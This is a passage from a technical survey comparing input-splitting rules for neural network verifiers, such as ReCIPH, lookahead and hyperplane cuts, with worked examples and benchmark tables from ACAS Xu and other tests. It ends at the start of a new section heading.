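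The backward pass need not be this slow, since in ReluVal it carries fewer numbers than the forward pass. The high share of time may therefore reflect how PyRAT computes the gradients more than the rule itself. But ERAN, the tool that introduced DeepPoly, spent a similar share of its time on gradients for the same problem, 19 of 28 seconds.

Durand also compared the running times of the two tools on one machine, without parallel processing. ERAN ran in two modes. The first bisects one input at a time. The second, its default, starts by cutting several inputs into several parts according to their smear scores, then bisects only where necessary.

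| Property | Networks | ERAN, bisection (seconds) | ERAN, default (seconds) | PyRAT with ReCIPH (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 1,411 | 370 | 112 |
| φ3 | 40 | 275 | 101 | 16 |
| φ4 | 42 | 118 | 82 | 17 |

On φ1, PyRAT was nearly 13 times faster than ERAN's bisection mode, although the two rules built trees of almost the same size when both ran inside PyRAT. Most of the difference in speed must therefore come from the time per box, including differences between the programs unrelated to scoring. The default mode computes gradients less often, which Durand thinks is one reason it is faster than plain bisection.

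### Mooring lines and sigmoid networks

The second test used a small industrial network that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms. It has seven inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons. One version uses ReLUs and the other uses sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that are not linear on any interval. The properties are confidential, and they are similar but not identical for the two versions. In this test, Durand compared ReCIPH only with bisecting the longest edge.

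| Version and bounds | Property | Longest edge (boxes) | ReCIPH (boxes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, DeepPoly | 1 | 2,897 | 843 | 3.4 |
| ReLU, DeepPoly | 2 | 37,917 | 6,565 | 5.8 |
| ReLU, DeepPoly | 3 | 6,515 | 993 | 6.6 |
| ReLU, DeepPoly | 4 | 9,105 | 1,531 | 5.9 |
| Sigmoid, zonotopes | 1 | 147 | 5 | 29 |
| Sigmoid, zonotopes | 2 (false) | 1,446,538 | 1,855 | 780 |
| Sigmoid, zonotopes | 3 (false) | timeout | 175,137 | – |
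| Sigmoid, zonotopes | 4 | 1,613 | 23 | 70 |

On the ReLU version, zonotopes gave almost the same ratios as DeepPoly, from 3.5 to 7.3. The sigmoid results show a practical advantage of ReCIPH, which needs only the coefficients at the output, whereas scores built on unstable ReLUs must be redefined for other activation functions. But the two largest savings on true properties come from trees that were already small, and the factor of 780 comes from a false property, where one rule may have reached a counterexample sooner.

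Lemesle and colleagues later ran PyRAT on the ReLU version with tighter bounds from constrained zonotopes, which add the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation for each unstable neuron. The total number of boxes for the four properties fell from 14,124 to 4,576, but the time rose from 95 seconds to 140 because each box took about five times as long.

### Fairness analysis with Libra

The program Libra measures bias in networks for tabular data. It looks for regions of the input space where changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changes the network's decision. Its exact analysis takes time exponential in the number of unstable neurons, so Libra first cuts the input space into boxes with at most U unstable neurons each. It abandons a box once its intervals become narrower than a limit L. The main result is the share of the input space that reaches the exact analysis.

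Libra's developers added ReCIPH to their tool and ran the comparison themselves. The baseline was Libra's default, which picks inputs at random.

| L | U | Random | ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 49.01% | 94.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 56.15% | 97.03% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 81.82% | 99.74% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 91.58% | 99.98% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, and Durand found it significantly worse than choosing the longest edge in his tests. The experiment is still informative because cutting the inputs with large output coefficients made neurons stable far more effectively than random cuts did, even though ReCIPH doesn't target stability directly.

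### Was the saving one to two orders of magnitude?

The abstract of *ReCIPH* reports a reduction in subproblems of "up to one to two orders of magnitude". Durand's tables support a reduction of one order of magnitude on some problems. Compared with bisecting the longest edge on ACAS Xu, ReCIPH reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 14 to 20 on φ3, φ4 and φ5, about 4 on φ1 and φ10, and 1.3 on φ9. On the ReLU mooring network, the factor was between 3 and 7.

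The reduction exceeds a factor of 100 only on the false sigmoid property. The largest reduction on a true property is a factor of 70, from a tree of 1,613 boxes. Compared with the smear score, ReCIPH achieves a tenfold reduction only on φ3, and it needed 50% more boxes on φ10. The abstract's other claim, that the score adds no computational overhead, holds up better because there is almost nothing left to compute once the bounds are known.

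Durand also supervised an attempt to learn a better rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The learned rules did not consistently reduce the number of boxes, and they took extra time to run.

### Large coefficients on nearly linear inputs

An input can have a large coefficient yet cause little or no relaxation error, as x2 does in the three-input example. Rubies-Royo and colleagues raised this objection against gradient scores, and it also applies to ReCIPH, even though ReCIPH takes its slopes from the relaxation.

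The number of useless cuts is limited when only one input has a misleadingly high score. Each cut halves that score, so the number of useless cuts on a path is about the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the score of the input that needs cutting. In the example, the ratio is 6 to 0.9, which gives three useless cuts. These add only six nodes because the verifier accepts one half after each cut. If it accepted neither half, three useless cuts would leave eight boxes that all still needed a cut of x3.

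The ACAS Xu results suggest that large coefficients are often a good guide to which input to bisect. This may be because every input of a trained network feeds many neurons, so an input that strongly affects the output also tends to strongly affect the unstable neurons. That would also explain the Libra result. The correlation can fail for a given network or box, and the small gain on φ9 may be an example.

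The same two expressions also suggest where the error lies. If an input bypasses the unstable neurons, f is linear in it, and its lower and upper coefficients are equal. A score of w_i·|a_i − b_i| would therefore be 0 for x1 and x2 and 1.8 for x3, and the proof would take 3 nodes. This score is the counterpart of the Hansen–Walster rule, which uses the width of the slope interval. It would fail completely with zonotopes, because their two bounds are always parallel. Durand's experiments do not include it.

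DPNeurifyFV's score avoids the problem differently, by using the coefficients at the unstable neurons instead of those at the output. Durand discusses that rule as closely related to his own, but his experiments do not compare the two.

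## Lookahead: bounding both halves before choosing

The scores described so far estimate a cut's effect from numbers for the uncut box. With lookahead, the verifier forms both halves for every coordinate and bounds f on each half before choosing which coordinate to cut. Solvers for integer programs use the same idea, called "strong branching". Bunel and colleagues applied it to input cuts in a rule they named BaBSB, where SB stands for "smart branching". BaBSB works in four steps.

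1. For each coordinate j, cut the box at the midpoint of j's interval to get two halves.
2. Compute a quick lower bound for f on each half.
3. Take the lower of the two bounds as the lookahead score of j.
4. Bisect the coordinate with the highest score.

With d inputs, lookahead takes 2d bounds per decision, or ten on ACAS Xu. These quick bounds only rank the coordinates. After the cut, the verifier of Bunel and colleagues bounds both halves again with slower, tighter linear programs.

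In the three-input example, f = 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + 2 ReLU(x3) − x3, if the verifier bounds the ReLU from below by 0, the scores are −0.4 for x1, −0.4 for x2 and 0.5 for x3. The rule therefore cuts x3, and the proof takes 3 nodes, compared with 7 for the smear score, 9 for ReCIPH and 19 for the longest edge. The steepness of f in x2 does not raise the score of x2, because the score depends only on the worse half.

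### One backward pass per half

Bunel and colleagues compute the quick bound with a method that Wong and Kolter proposed in 2018 for robust optimization. It confines each unstable ReLU, with input range l to u, between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The verifier starts from the formula for f and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum lies at a corner of the box.

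This method proves the three-input property at the root, because its lower line for ReLU(x3) has slope one half. The two-layer network from the discussion of smear scores is a better illustration. Its inputs are x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 2], and its neurons compute

n1 = 3 − x1 − x2, n2 = x2 − x1 − 1, n3 = r1 − 2 r2 and n4 = r1 + r2,

where r1 = ReLU(n1) and so on. We lower the constant in the output by 1, so that f = 2.5 + r3 − r4 and the true minimum is 0.5. On the whole box the quick bound is −0.23, so the verifier has to cut.

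Take the half where x2 is at least 1.

1. The neurons n1 and n4 are never negative there, so r1 = n1 and r4 = n4. The range of n2 is −1 to 1, and the range of n3 is −1 to 2.
2. r3 has a positive coefficient in f, so its lower line, ⅔ n3, replaces it. This gives f ≥ 2.5 + ⅔ n3 − n4, which equals 2.5 − ⅓ r1 − 7/3 r2.
3. r2 now has a negative coefficient, so its upper line, ½ n2 + ½, replaces it. The result is f ≥ 1.5 + 1.5 x1 − ⅚ x2, whose minimum on this half is −0.17, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2.

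The other three halves work the same way.

| Half | Range of n2 | Range of n3 | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 at most 0.5 | −1.5 to 1 | −1.1 to 3.8 | −0.28 |
| x1 at least 0.5 | −2 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 3.1 | 1.10 |
| x2 at most 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | 2.50 |
| x2 at least 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −0.17 |

The scores are −0.28 for x1 and −0.17 for x2, so the rule cuts x2. For one of the halves produced by cutting x1, the bound is lower than the bound on the whole box, even though the half is smaller. The cut changed the slopes of the lines, and the new lines fit worse at the corner that determines the bound. Keeping the parent's bound in such cases, as DPNeurifyFV does for its neurons, avoids this.

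The first step takes most of the computation, because every hidden neuron after the first layer needs its own backward pass to find its range. By a rough count, finding the ranges for an ACAS Xu network takes about 1.3 million multiplications, while the final pass for f takes about 13,000.

Lookahead needs to recompute the ranges for each half. Reusing the ranges from the uncut box leaves the lines unchanged, and therefore the linear function too. One half of every cut contains the corner where that function is lowest, so every coordinate gets the same score, the bound on the uncut box.

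With reused ranges, the bound changes only on the better half, where it rises by |a_j|·w_j/2, where a_j is the coefficient of input j in the lower expression and w_j is the input's width. Ranking by the better half would then be much the same as using ReCIPH. *Closing the Loop* describes BaBSB as a score that typically uses coefficients the verifier has already computed, so an implementation called BaBSB may not bound any halves.

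### Ten bounds for every cut

Ten quick bounds hardly matter to a verifier that solves hundreds of linear programs in every box, as that of Bunel and colleagues does.

The extra computation is much more noticeable if the regular bound is also a single fast pass. The verifier can reuse the two bounds for the coordinate it cuts. A tree with n accepted boxes has n − 1 cuts, so lookahead then takes 10(n − 1) + 1 bounds instead of 2n − 1, about five times as many. Without reuse, it takes about six times as many. The rule therefore has to shrink the tree more than fivefold before it saves any computation. Running time may compare better on a GPU, which can bound many boxes at once, if there are too few open boxes to use its full capacity without lookahead.

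Some of the extra bounding also saves work later. The two halves of a cut together cover the whole box, so the lower of their two bounds is valid on the whole box. If that lower bound is positive for any coordinate, the verifier has proved the property on the box and can accept it without computing more bounds.

### Worse half, better half or product

Bunel and colleagues score a coordinate by its worse half, but they mention the better half and the product of the two bounds as alternatives. These scores lead to different choices in the three-input example. The last column shows the product of the gains, which are the increases over the root's bound of −0.4.

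| Coordinate | Worse half | Better half | Product of bounds | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| x2 | −0.4 | 2.6 | −1.04 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Scoring by the better half selects x2. The verifier accepts the upper half, and on the lower half the rule selects x2 again, with a score of 1.1 against 0.5 for x3. The score of x2 doesn't fall below that of x3 until the third cut, when it drops to 0.35. This rule and the smear score both produce a tree of 7 nodes because bisecting a steep linear input gives one half with a very good bound.

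The product of the bounds gives the right answer here but is unsafe, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A cut that leaves both halves at −2 would score 4 and could beat a cut that proves the property on both. Multiplying the gains avoids this, because the product is large only if both halves improve. It still distinguishes between cuts whose worse halves have the same bound.

Scoring a cut by its worse half makes sense for a true property, since the verifier must eventually prove both halves, but this score doesn't account for how many boxes remain open. Suppose the bound on a box is −0.95. One cut gives −0.92 on both halves, and another gives −0.95 on one half and 0.5 on the other. The first cut has the better worse-half score but leaves two open boxes, while the second leaves one. If each further level of cuts raises every bound by 0.1, each open box needs ten more levels,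 so the first cut ends with 2,048 accepted boxes and the second with 1,025.

### What lookahead saved on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues tested 188 ACAS Xu properties on a single processor core, with a two-hour limit for each. BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex, the best earlier tool tested, settled 149 (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB reached the same share in about a hundredth of the time.

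This gap is weak evidence about the selection rule, because Reluplex differs in almost everything else. It splits neurons, uses a looser relaxation, and relies on a different, possibly slower linear programming solver. The experiments included other verifiers that make it possible to change roughly one component at a time.

| From | To | What changes | Effect on ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | reluBaB | Recomputes the neurons' ranges after every cut | Large gain |
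| reluBaB | BaB | Bisects the longest edge instead of splitting a neuron | Small difference |
| BaB | BaBSB | Chooses the coordinate by lookahead | Large gain |

The first step isn't a perfectly clean comparison, since Planet is a separate program with a different solver. The last step isolates the splitting rule, because BaB and BaBSB run in the same program with the same linear programs and differ only in how they choose the coordinate. The tenfold reduction in nodes on 20 properties mentioned earlier comes from this last step. Together with the slightly shorter time per node, it implies a speedup of roughly 12 times. The time per node may have fallen, despite the extra bounds, because better cuts leave fewer unstable neurons, which makes the linear programs easier.

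A factor of ten is within the range Durand measured for ReCIPH against the longest edge, which was 1.3 to 20 across properties. The two studies used different bounds and different sets of properties, so they don't show which rule is better.

The advantage did not hold for every kind of network. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 test problems in which the neurons within a layer are highly correlated. Although these networks have only 5 to 25 inputs, BaB and BaBSB did worst of all the methods, and a mixed-integer programming solver did best. Splitting one neuron in such a layer also narrows the ranges of the neurons correlated with it, which may explain why Bunel and colleagues recommend neuron splits for these networks.

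Lookahead is harder still on images, because with 784 pixels the rule has to bound 1,568 halves for every decision. On a small digit-recognition network, BaBSB settled some of the easy properties within 100 seconds, but far fewer than the mixed-integer solver did.

### Coordinates that lookahead never cuts

Unlike the smear score, the worse-half score doesn't include the width of the interval, so repeated cuts of one coordinate need not lower its score. If no single cut raises the bound on the worse half, all coordinates tie, and cutting one of them need not break the tie. Consider

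g = 1 + 0.1 z + 2 ReLU(x + y) − (x + y),

with z, x and y all in [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.9. With 0 as the lower line for the ReLU, the bound at the root is 1 − 0.1 − 2 = −1.1.

| Coordinate | Lower half | Upper half | Worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| x | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| y | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Making the neuron stable requires cutting both x and y. After only one of these cuts, the neuron is still unstable on both halves, and one half still contains the corner x = y = 1, where the bound is lowest. So x and y score the same as z, even though cutting z doesn't help. A program that breaks ties by choosing the first coordinate, here z, cuts z. Both halves have the same three-way tie, so it cuts z again, and the search never ends.

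The better half's bound distinguishes z from x and y, since it reaches −0.1 for x and y but only −1.0 for z. A verifier that uses this bound to break ties cuts x first and completes the proof in 15 nodes. The product of gains doesn't help by itself, because one factor is zero for all three coordinates. Replacing zero gains with a small positive number before multiplying would solve this and would still select x3 in the three-input example.

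Exact ties like this depend on a lower line that stays at 0. When a method adjusts its lines to each neuron's range, the bounds on the halves usually differ a little, but a rule can still bisect one coordinate many times for tiny gains.

A crude quick bound can also cause ties. Interval arithmetic treats ReLU(x3) and x3 as unrelated. On the half of the three-input example where x3 is positive, both range from 0 to 0.9, so interval arithmetic gives 2 ReLU(x3) − x3 a lower bound of −0.9, the same as at the root. As a result, x3 ties with x1 and x2 at a score of −0.4, even though it is the only useful dimension to cut.

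### Alternating with the longest edge

Boetius and colleagues use interval arithmetic for the quick bounds. Their regular bounding method is CROWN, which is tighter but slower. They also score each coordinate by its better half, taking either the highest lower bound or the lowest upper bound. This suits their probabilistic problem because the verifier adds up the probability of all boxes on which the property provably holds or provably fails. Settling one half therefore tightens the answer immediately, even if the other half's bounds don't improve.

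They round the bounds to four decimal places and break ties at random. They note that without these steps, very loose interval bounds could make the rule split the same dimension repeatedly. Random choices make this unlikely but don't rule it out.

For that, they use the alternating rule described earlier, which they call BaBSB-LongestEdge-k. It cuts the longest edge at every k-th level of the search tree.

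Even with the guarantee, the verifier can do a lot of repeated work. Suppose it alternates in this way on g, with k = 10, the worse-half score, and ties going to the first coordinate. It cuts z nine times on every path before the first longest-edge cut, which goes to x. By then there are 512 open boxes that all need the same cuts of x and y. A smaller k reduces this repetition but replaces more of lookahead's good choices with longest-edge cuts, so a sensible tie-break also helps.

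Boetius and colleagues compared the three rules on 18 fairness problems from FairSquare, an earlier verifier, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Longest edge | 8 of 18 |
| BaBSB | 18 of 18 |
| BaBSB-LongestEdge-10 | 18 of 18 |

The alternating rule took slightly longer per problem than BaBSB, so the guarantee added little time here. Splitting the longest edge was faster on four easy problems, presumably because that rule doesn't bound any halves before choosing. In a separate run that kept BaBSB but replaced CROWN with interval arithmetic as the regular bound, the number of problems solved fell from 18 to 14. The selection rule therefore mattered more than the bounding method on these problems, whereas ReluVal's experiments suggested the opposite.

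The benchmark is hard for the longest-edge rule, though, because it mixes different kinds of input. Age and capital gain start with infinite width, so the rule splits them before it separates the sexes, which the fairness property compares. The networks are also tiny, with one or two hidden neurons. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for lookahead on mixed inputs than on ACAS Xu, where Boetius and colleagues ran only BaBSB.

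Lookahead did not make every fairness problem quick to verify either. With the inputs restricted to realistic ranges, one problem that had taken 56 seconds ran for more than 15 minutes with all three rules. The suspected cause is an intricate decision boundary in a region that the restriction makes more probable.

### Cutting later states of a feedback system

When a network controls a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. *Closing the Loop* verifies such feedback systems by chaining many time steps into one large graph. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, can bisect the initial state, which is an ordinary input cut, or the state at a later step.

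One experiment compared a version of CLIPPER that could cut only the initial state with one that could also cut later states. Both stopped at 96 boxes. The measure was the volume of the computed set of final states, where smaller means tighter.

| System | Cuts allowed | Time (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial state only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Later states too | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
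| Attitude control | Initial state only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Later states too | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Cutting later states made the result 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter and took 15% to 25% longer. The experiment tests input cuts, but it varies where the verifier may cut, not how it chooses among coordinates. Like shadow prices, CLIPPER's score predicts the improvement, in this case from the size of the bound's gradient, and never bounds the halves. So the result isn't evidence for or against lookahead as a way to choose an input.

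### Looking two cuts ahead

The tie in g disappears if the verifier looks two cuts ahead. If it cuts x first and then makes the best second cut on each half, the worst bound is −0.1, but if it cuts z first, the worst bound is still −1.1.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied lookahead of this depth in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, but only for neuron splits. They added it to two verifiers, Marabou and the GPU-based α,β-CROWN. Because a network can have thousands of unstable neurons, the verifier first shortlists 10 or 15 using a quickly computed score. It simulates splitting each one, uses a simpler rule to choose a second split in each resulting case, and scores the outcome. It does this only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most damage, and then returns to its usual rule.

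In Marabou, if the two cases make a and b other neurons stable, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Stabilizing 9 and 1 gives a score of about 0.8, while 5 and 5 gives about 2.3. Like the product of gains, the score is higher for cuts that help on both sides.

On an easy problem, lookahead raised Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, lookahead took 7 seconds but cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

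The overall results were uneven. The largest gain was on a benchmark built from patterns of neuron activity, where Marabou solved 47 of 235 problems instead of 30. That gain depended heavily on how many levels of the tree used lookahead. Marabou solved the 47 with lookahead on the top five levels, but only 36 with lookahead on the top four or six. On digit-recognition networks, the change ranged from three fewer problems solved to eleven more, out of 500.

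The gains in α,β-CROWN were steadier but smaller. Its standard rule, filtered smart branching, already bounds both cases for each neuron on a shortlist, so Davis and colleagues regard it as lookahead of depth one. Among problems that needed branching, looking two splits ahead for the first five rounds made the verifier 15% to 24% faster on average and let it solve 413 problems instead of 411. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first step of lookahead.

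Davis and colleagues also use the simulated splits to tighten bounds. If a neuron's input is at least 0.1 in one case and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 everywhere, so the neuron is stable before any real split. On a benchmark of networks from computer systems, this tightening reduced Marabou's average time on solved problems from 148 to 115 seconds. They did not use it in α,β-CROWN, where tightening one neuron's range can loosen other bounds.

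The same reasoning holds for input cuts, since the two halves of a box also cover it. Each of the ten halves bounded for an ACAS Xu decision can therefore help narrow the neurons' ranges on the current box, including the halves of coordinates that the verifier does not cut.

Looking two cuts ahead is also practical with so few inputs. Five coordinates give 10 halves and 60 distinct quarters, so choosing one cut requires computing 70 bounds. The top five levels of the tree contain at most 31 cuts, so limiting the two-cut lookahead to those levels requires at most 2,170 bounds. That is too many for a tree of a few hundred boxes, but few for a tree of a hundred thousand or more, which some ACAS Xu properties have required.

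## When no single coordinate is a good cut

The selection rules so far all choose one coordinate to bisect. If a neuron depends on a combination of inputs, bisecting any one of them may leave it unstable on both halves. Some verifiers therefore cut at an angle, along the hyperplane where a neuron switches on or off. This hyperplane is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three.

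### A neuron on the diagonal

For a neuron with input z = x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], bisecting x1 gives one half where z ranges from −2 to 1 and another where it ranges from −1 to 2, so the neuron is unstable on both. Bisecting x2 has the same effect. Cutting both coordinates gives four squares. The neuron is stable on two of them, but the other two lie on the diagonal x1 = x2 and repeat the original problem at half the size. After k rounds there are 4^k boxes, and the neuron is still unstable on the 2^k boxes along the diagonal. A single cut along x1 = x2 would make it stable on both sides.

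The effect on a proof depends on the margin. Consider

f = 0.01 + 2 ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2),

which equals 0.01 + |x1 − x2|. Suppose the verifier bounds an unstable ReLU from below by 0. On a box that the diagonal crosses, the lower bound is then 0.01 minus the largest value of x1 − x2. The verifier can accept the box only if that value is below 0.01, which means that the box contains a piece of the diagonal spanning less than 0.01 in x1. The whole diagonal spans 2, so the proof needs more than 200 accepted boxes, whichever coordinates the rule chooses. Alternating between x1 and x2 takes 1,275 nodes, while the diagonal cut takes 3.

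A lower line of slope one half would prove this property without any cut, as it did in the three-input example. But sloped lines aren't always enough, and the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron depends on all five inputs and the verifier cuts each interval into N pieces, the number of boxes on which the neuron stays unstable grows roughly as N^4.

### Cutting along a neuron's hyperplane

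*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, which makes slanted cuts. Neurify picks the unstable neuron with the largest output gradient and treats its two states as separate cases. A linear programming solver then checks whether any input in each case could violate the property.

In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) present DCut, a tool that combines slanted cuts with the fast bounding methods that verifiers normally use on boxes.

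1. Bound the network on the current region, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property, accept the region. Otherwise, test a point such as the middle of the region's input ranges for a counterexample.
3. Choose an unstable neuron. DCut works backwards through the network, scores each neuron from its bounds and weights, and takes the highest score.
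4. Form up to three subproblems. The neuron is active where its lower expression is at least zero and inactive where its upper expression is at most zero. The third subproblem covers the inputs in between, where the expressions don't determine its state. A linear programming solver discards any subproblem that contains no inputs.
5. For each remaining subproblem, build a new basis, meaning a new set of coordinates for the input space. One new coordinate is proportional to the neuron's expression, so the cut becomes an ordinary limit on that coordinate. The solver finds the range of every new coordinate, taking into account the original box and all earlier cuts on the path.
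6. Repeat from step 1 on each subproblem.

The change of basis is linear, so DCut can add it as an extra layer in front of the network and bound the result with an existing method. DCut finds the range of each new coordinate by solving two linear programs, one for each end. Each program is small because it contains only the inputs and the cuts, not the network's neurons. But with five inputs and three subproblems, each cut requires 30 programs, plus the checks for empty subproblems.

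Hjort and Rezine give no formula for the neuron score and say that the neuron could even be chosen at random. In the three-input example, the only candidate is ReLU(x3). Splitting on its hyperplane, x3 = 0, is the same as cutting x3 at its midpoint, so the proof takes 3 nodes.

### What the tilted box costs

The ranges of the new coordinates form a tilted box around the subproblem, and this box can contain inputs outside the subproblem. Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs as x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y in [0, 1]. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Neurify's sloped lines give an upper bound of 1.5 on the whole square.

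DCut cuts along x = y. On the half where y is at least x, the new coordinates are (y − x)/√2, which ranges from 0 to 0.71, and (x + y)/√2, which ranges from 0 to 1.41. The half is a triangle of area ½, but the tilted box defined by these ranges has area 1, the same as the original square. The output on this half is y, and one corner of the box lies outside the square at x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, so the upper bound is still 1.5.

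DCut therefore bounds each subproblem a second time in the original coordinates, keeping the information it already has about the neurons. In one half, the neuron is active, so the output is y, which is at most 1 on the original square. The other half works the same way, so a single cut proves the property.

Coordinate cuts never complete this proof, but only because its margin is zero. If the property allowed outputs up to 1.01, alternating cuts between x and y would complete it in 35 nodes.

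### Neurons in deeper layers

A slanted cut is less effective if the neuron's lower and upper expressions differ. In the two-layer network from the discussion of smear scores, x1 lies in [0, 1], x2 lies in [0, 2], and the unstable neurons have inputs n2 = x2 − x1 − 1 and n3 = r1 − 2 r2. With the sloped lines that DCut uses, n3 lies between (7 − x1 − 5 x2)/3 and (11 − x1 − 5 x2)/3. The lower expression proves the neuron active on 65% of the box, and the upper expression proves it inactive only at a single corner. The neuron's state remains undecided on the other 35%, although the neuron is inactive on only about 8% of the box.

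Cutting on n2 avoids this, because its two expressions are identical. The line x2 = x1 + 1 divides the box into two parts, and n2 is stable on both. The verifier LayerSAR, from *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), uses this idea. It always cuts on the unstable neuron with the widest range in the earliest layer that still has unstable neurons. Each neuron's two expressions are always identical in that layer, so each cut makes at least one more neuron stable.

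A path therefore cannot have more cuts than the network had unstable neurons at the start, which is at most 300 for an ACAS Xu network. The guarantee holds even if the margin is zero. DCut can choose a deeper neuron and has no such guarantee, as Hjort and Rezine acknowledge.

LayerSAR keeps the original coordinates and stores the slanted cuts as a separate list of constraints. Every few cuts, it solves linear programs to shrink the box to fit these constraints. On properties φ1 to φ4, it settled all 180 instances in 188 seconds. Neurify left five φ2 instances unsettled after an hour each. On the other three properties, which both tools finished, LayerSAR took 125 seconds and Neurify 1,622. Both make slanted cuts, so this comparison doesn't show whether such cuts are better than coordinate cuts. The tools also differ in their relaxations and in how they search for counterexamples.

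With enough slanted cuts, a verifier can remove all relaxation error. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space along the neurons' hyperplanes until the network is linear on every piece. The same pieces can then be reused to check other properties of that network. However, the number of pieces can become very large, and the paper tests the method on small networks for two synthetic tasks.

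### DCut's results on ACAS Xu

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, which bisects coordinates by smear score, on the ACAS Xu networks and properties from ReluVal's experiments. ReluVal was the only baseline, so the results don't directly show how DCut compares with longest-edge bisection, ReCIPH or lookahead.

| Share of instances where DCut had | φ1 (44 instances) | φ3 (39 instances) | All properties |
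|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer subproblems | 86% | 100% | 94% |
| Lower average depth | 23% | 87% | 46% |
| Shorter running time | – | – | 12% |

DCut sometimes accepted far fewer subproblems than ReluVal. On one φ1 instance, DCut accepted 17,532 and ReluVal 621,592, a factor of 35. On one φ3 instance, the counts were 64 and 33,000, a factor of more than 500. Hjort and Rezine chose these instances to illustrate how deep the trees went, so these factors don't indicate the typical saving.

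Coordinate cuts produced fewer subproblems than slanted cuts on 6 of the 44 φ1 instances. DCut's trees for φ1 also usually had a greater average depth than ReluVal's, despite having fewer subproblems. Hjort and Rezine suggest this may be because slanted cuts settle the easy regions early and leave only hard ones deep in the tree, or because the score they use to select neurons sometimes leads to a bad choice.

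ReluVal was usually faster, even though DCut had fewer subproblems on 94% of instances. DCut had a shorter running time on only 12%, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. 91% of DCut's runs finished within 10 seconds, and the longest took 146 seconds.

A faster way to enclose the subproblems might help. Koller and colleagues, whose verifier can also cut along a neuron's hyperplane, compared exact bounds on the resulting regions with a fast approximation. On the 45 φ1 instances, the exact bounds needed an average of 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds, while the approximation needed 277.6 subproblems and 1 second. DCut uses a different kind of enclosure, so it might not get the same speedup.

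It is also unclear how much of DCut's reduction in subproblems comes from the slanted cuts. DCut uses Neurify's relaxation, which, according to Neurify's developers, removes 59.64% more overestimation error on average than ReluVal's. Hjort and Rezine don't report a version that combines this relaxation with coordinate cuts.

In Durand's experiments, PyRAT with smear scores needed fewer boxes for all 45 φ1 networks together than DCut accepted on its single φ1 example. This is the closest comparison, though not a direct test of the cuts, because the two programs bound the network differently. Still, it shows that coordinate cuts can do far better on φ1 than the ReluVal baseline suggests.

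The case for slanted cuts is stronger on φ3, where DCut needed fewer subproblems on every instance. Hjort and Rezine suspect that their method works best when a property depends on a strong correlation between some inputs. They suggest using methods that need less computation for other properties, but have not yet found a way to tell in advance which properties would benefit from slanted cuts.

### Slanted constraints on ordinary boxes

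A verifier can also benefit from slanted constraints while still bisecting coordinates. The method of Zhou and colleagues reuses the linear lower bound on f. Wherever this bound is positive, the property is proved, so the verifier only needs to examine the rest of the box. The verifier shrinks the box around that part, using a simple formula for each coordinate instead of a linear program.

In the three-input example, the lower bound on f is 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 − x3. It is zero or negative only where x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most −0.87 and x3 is at least 0.5. On this smaller box, ReLU(x3) is stable and the new lower bound is 1, so the proof needs no cut.

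Shrinking the box doesn't help with the diagonal neuron, though, because the smallest axis-aligned box around the inputs with x1 ≤ x2 is the whole square, even though those inputs fill only half of it. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a second method, complete clipping, which applies the slanted constraints directly when it bounds each neuron. They added both methods to α,β-CROWN and tested them on ACAS Xu.

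| Version | Subproblems | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7,154,387 | 280.5 |
| Shrinking the box before each cut | 3,124,100 | 151.4 |
| Shrinking the two halves after each cut | 2,557,715 | 150.3 |
| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 168.6 |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems but took 12% longer than shrinking the two halves, because it does more work on each subproblem. Koller and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they shrank the input set in their verifier. On ACAS Xu, shrinking reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest run from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but increased the average time from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. They explain that ordinary input splitting is already fast on networks with so few inputs.

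## What current verifiers use and what ACAS Xu can still show

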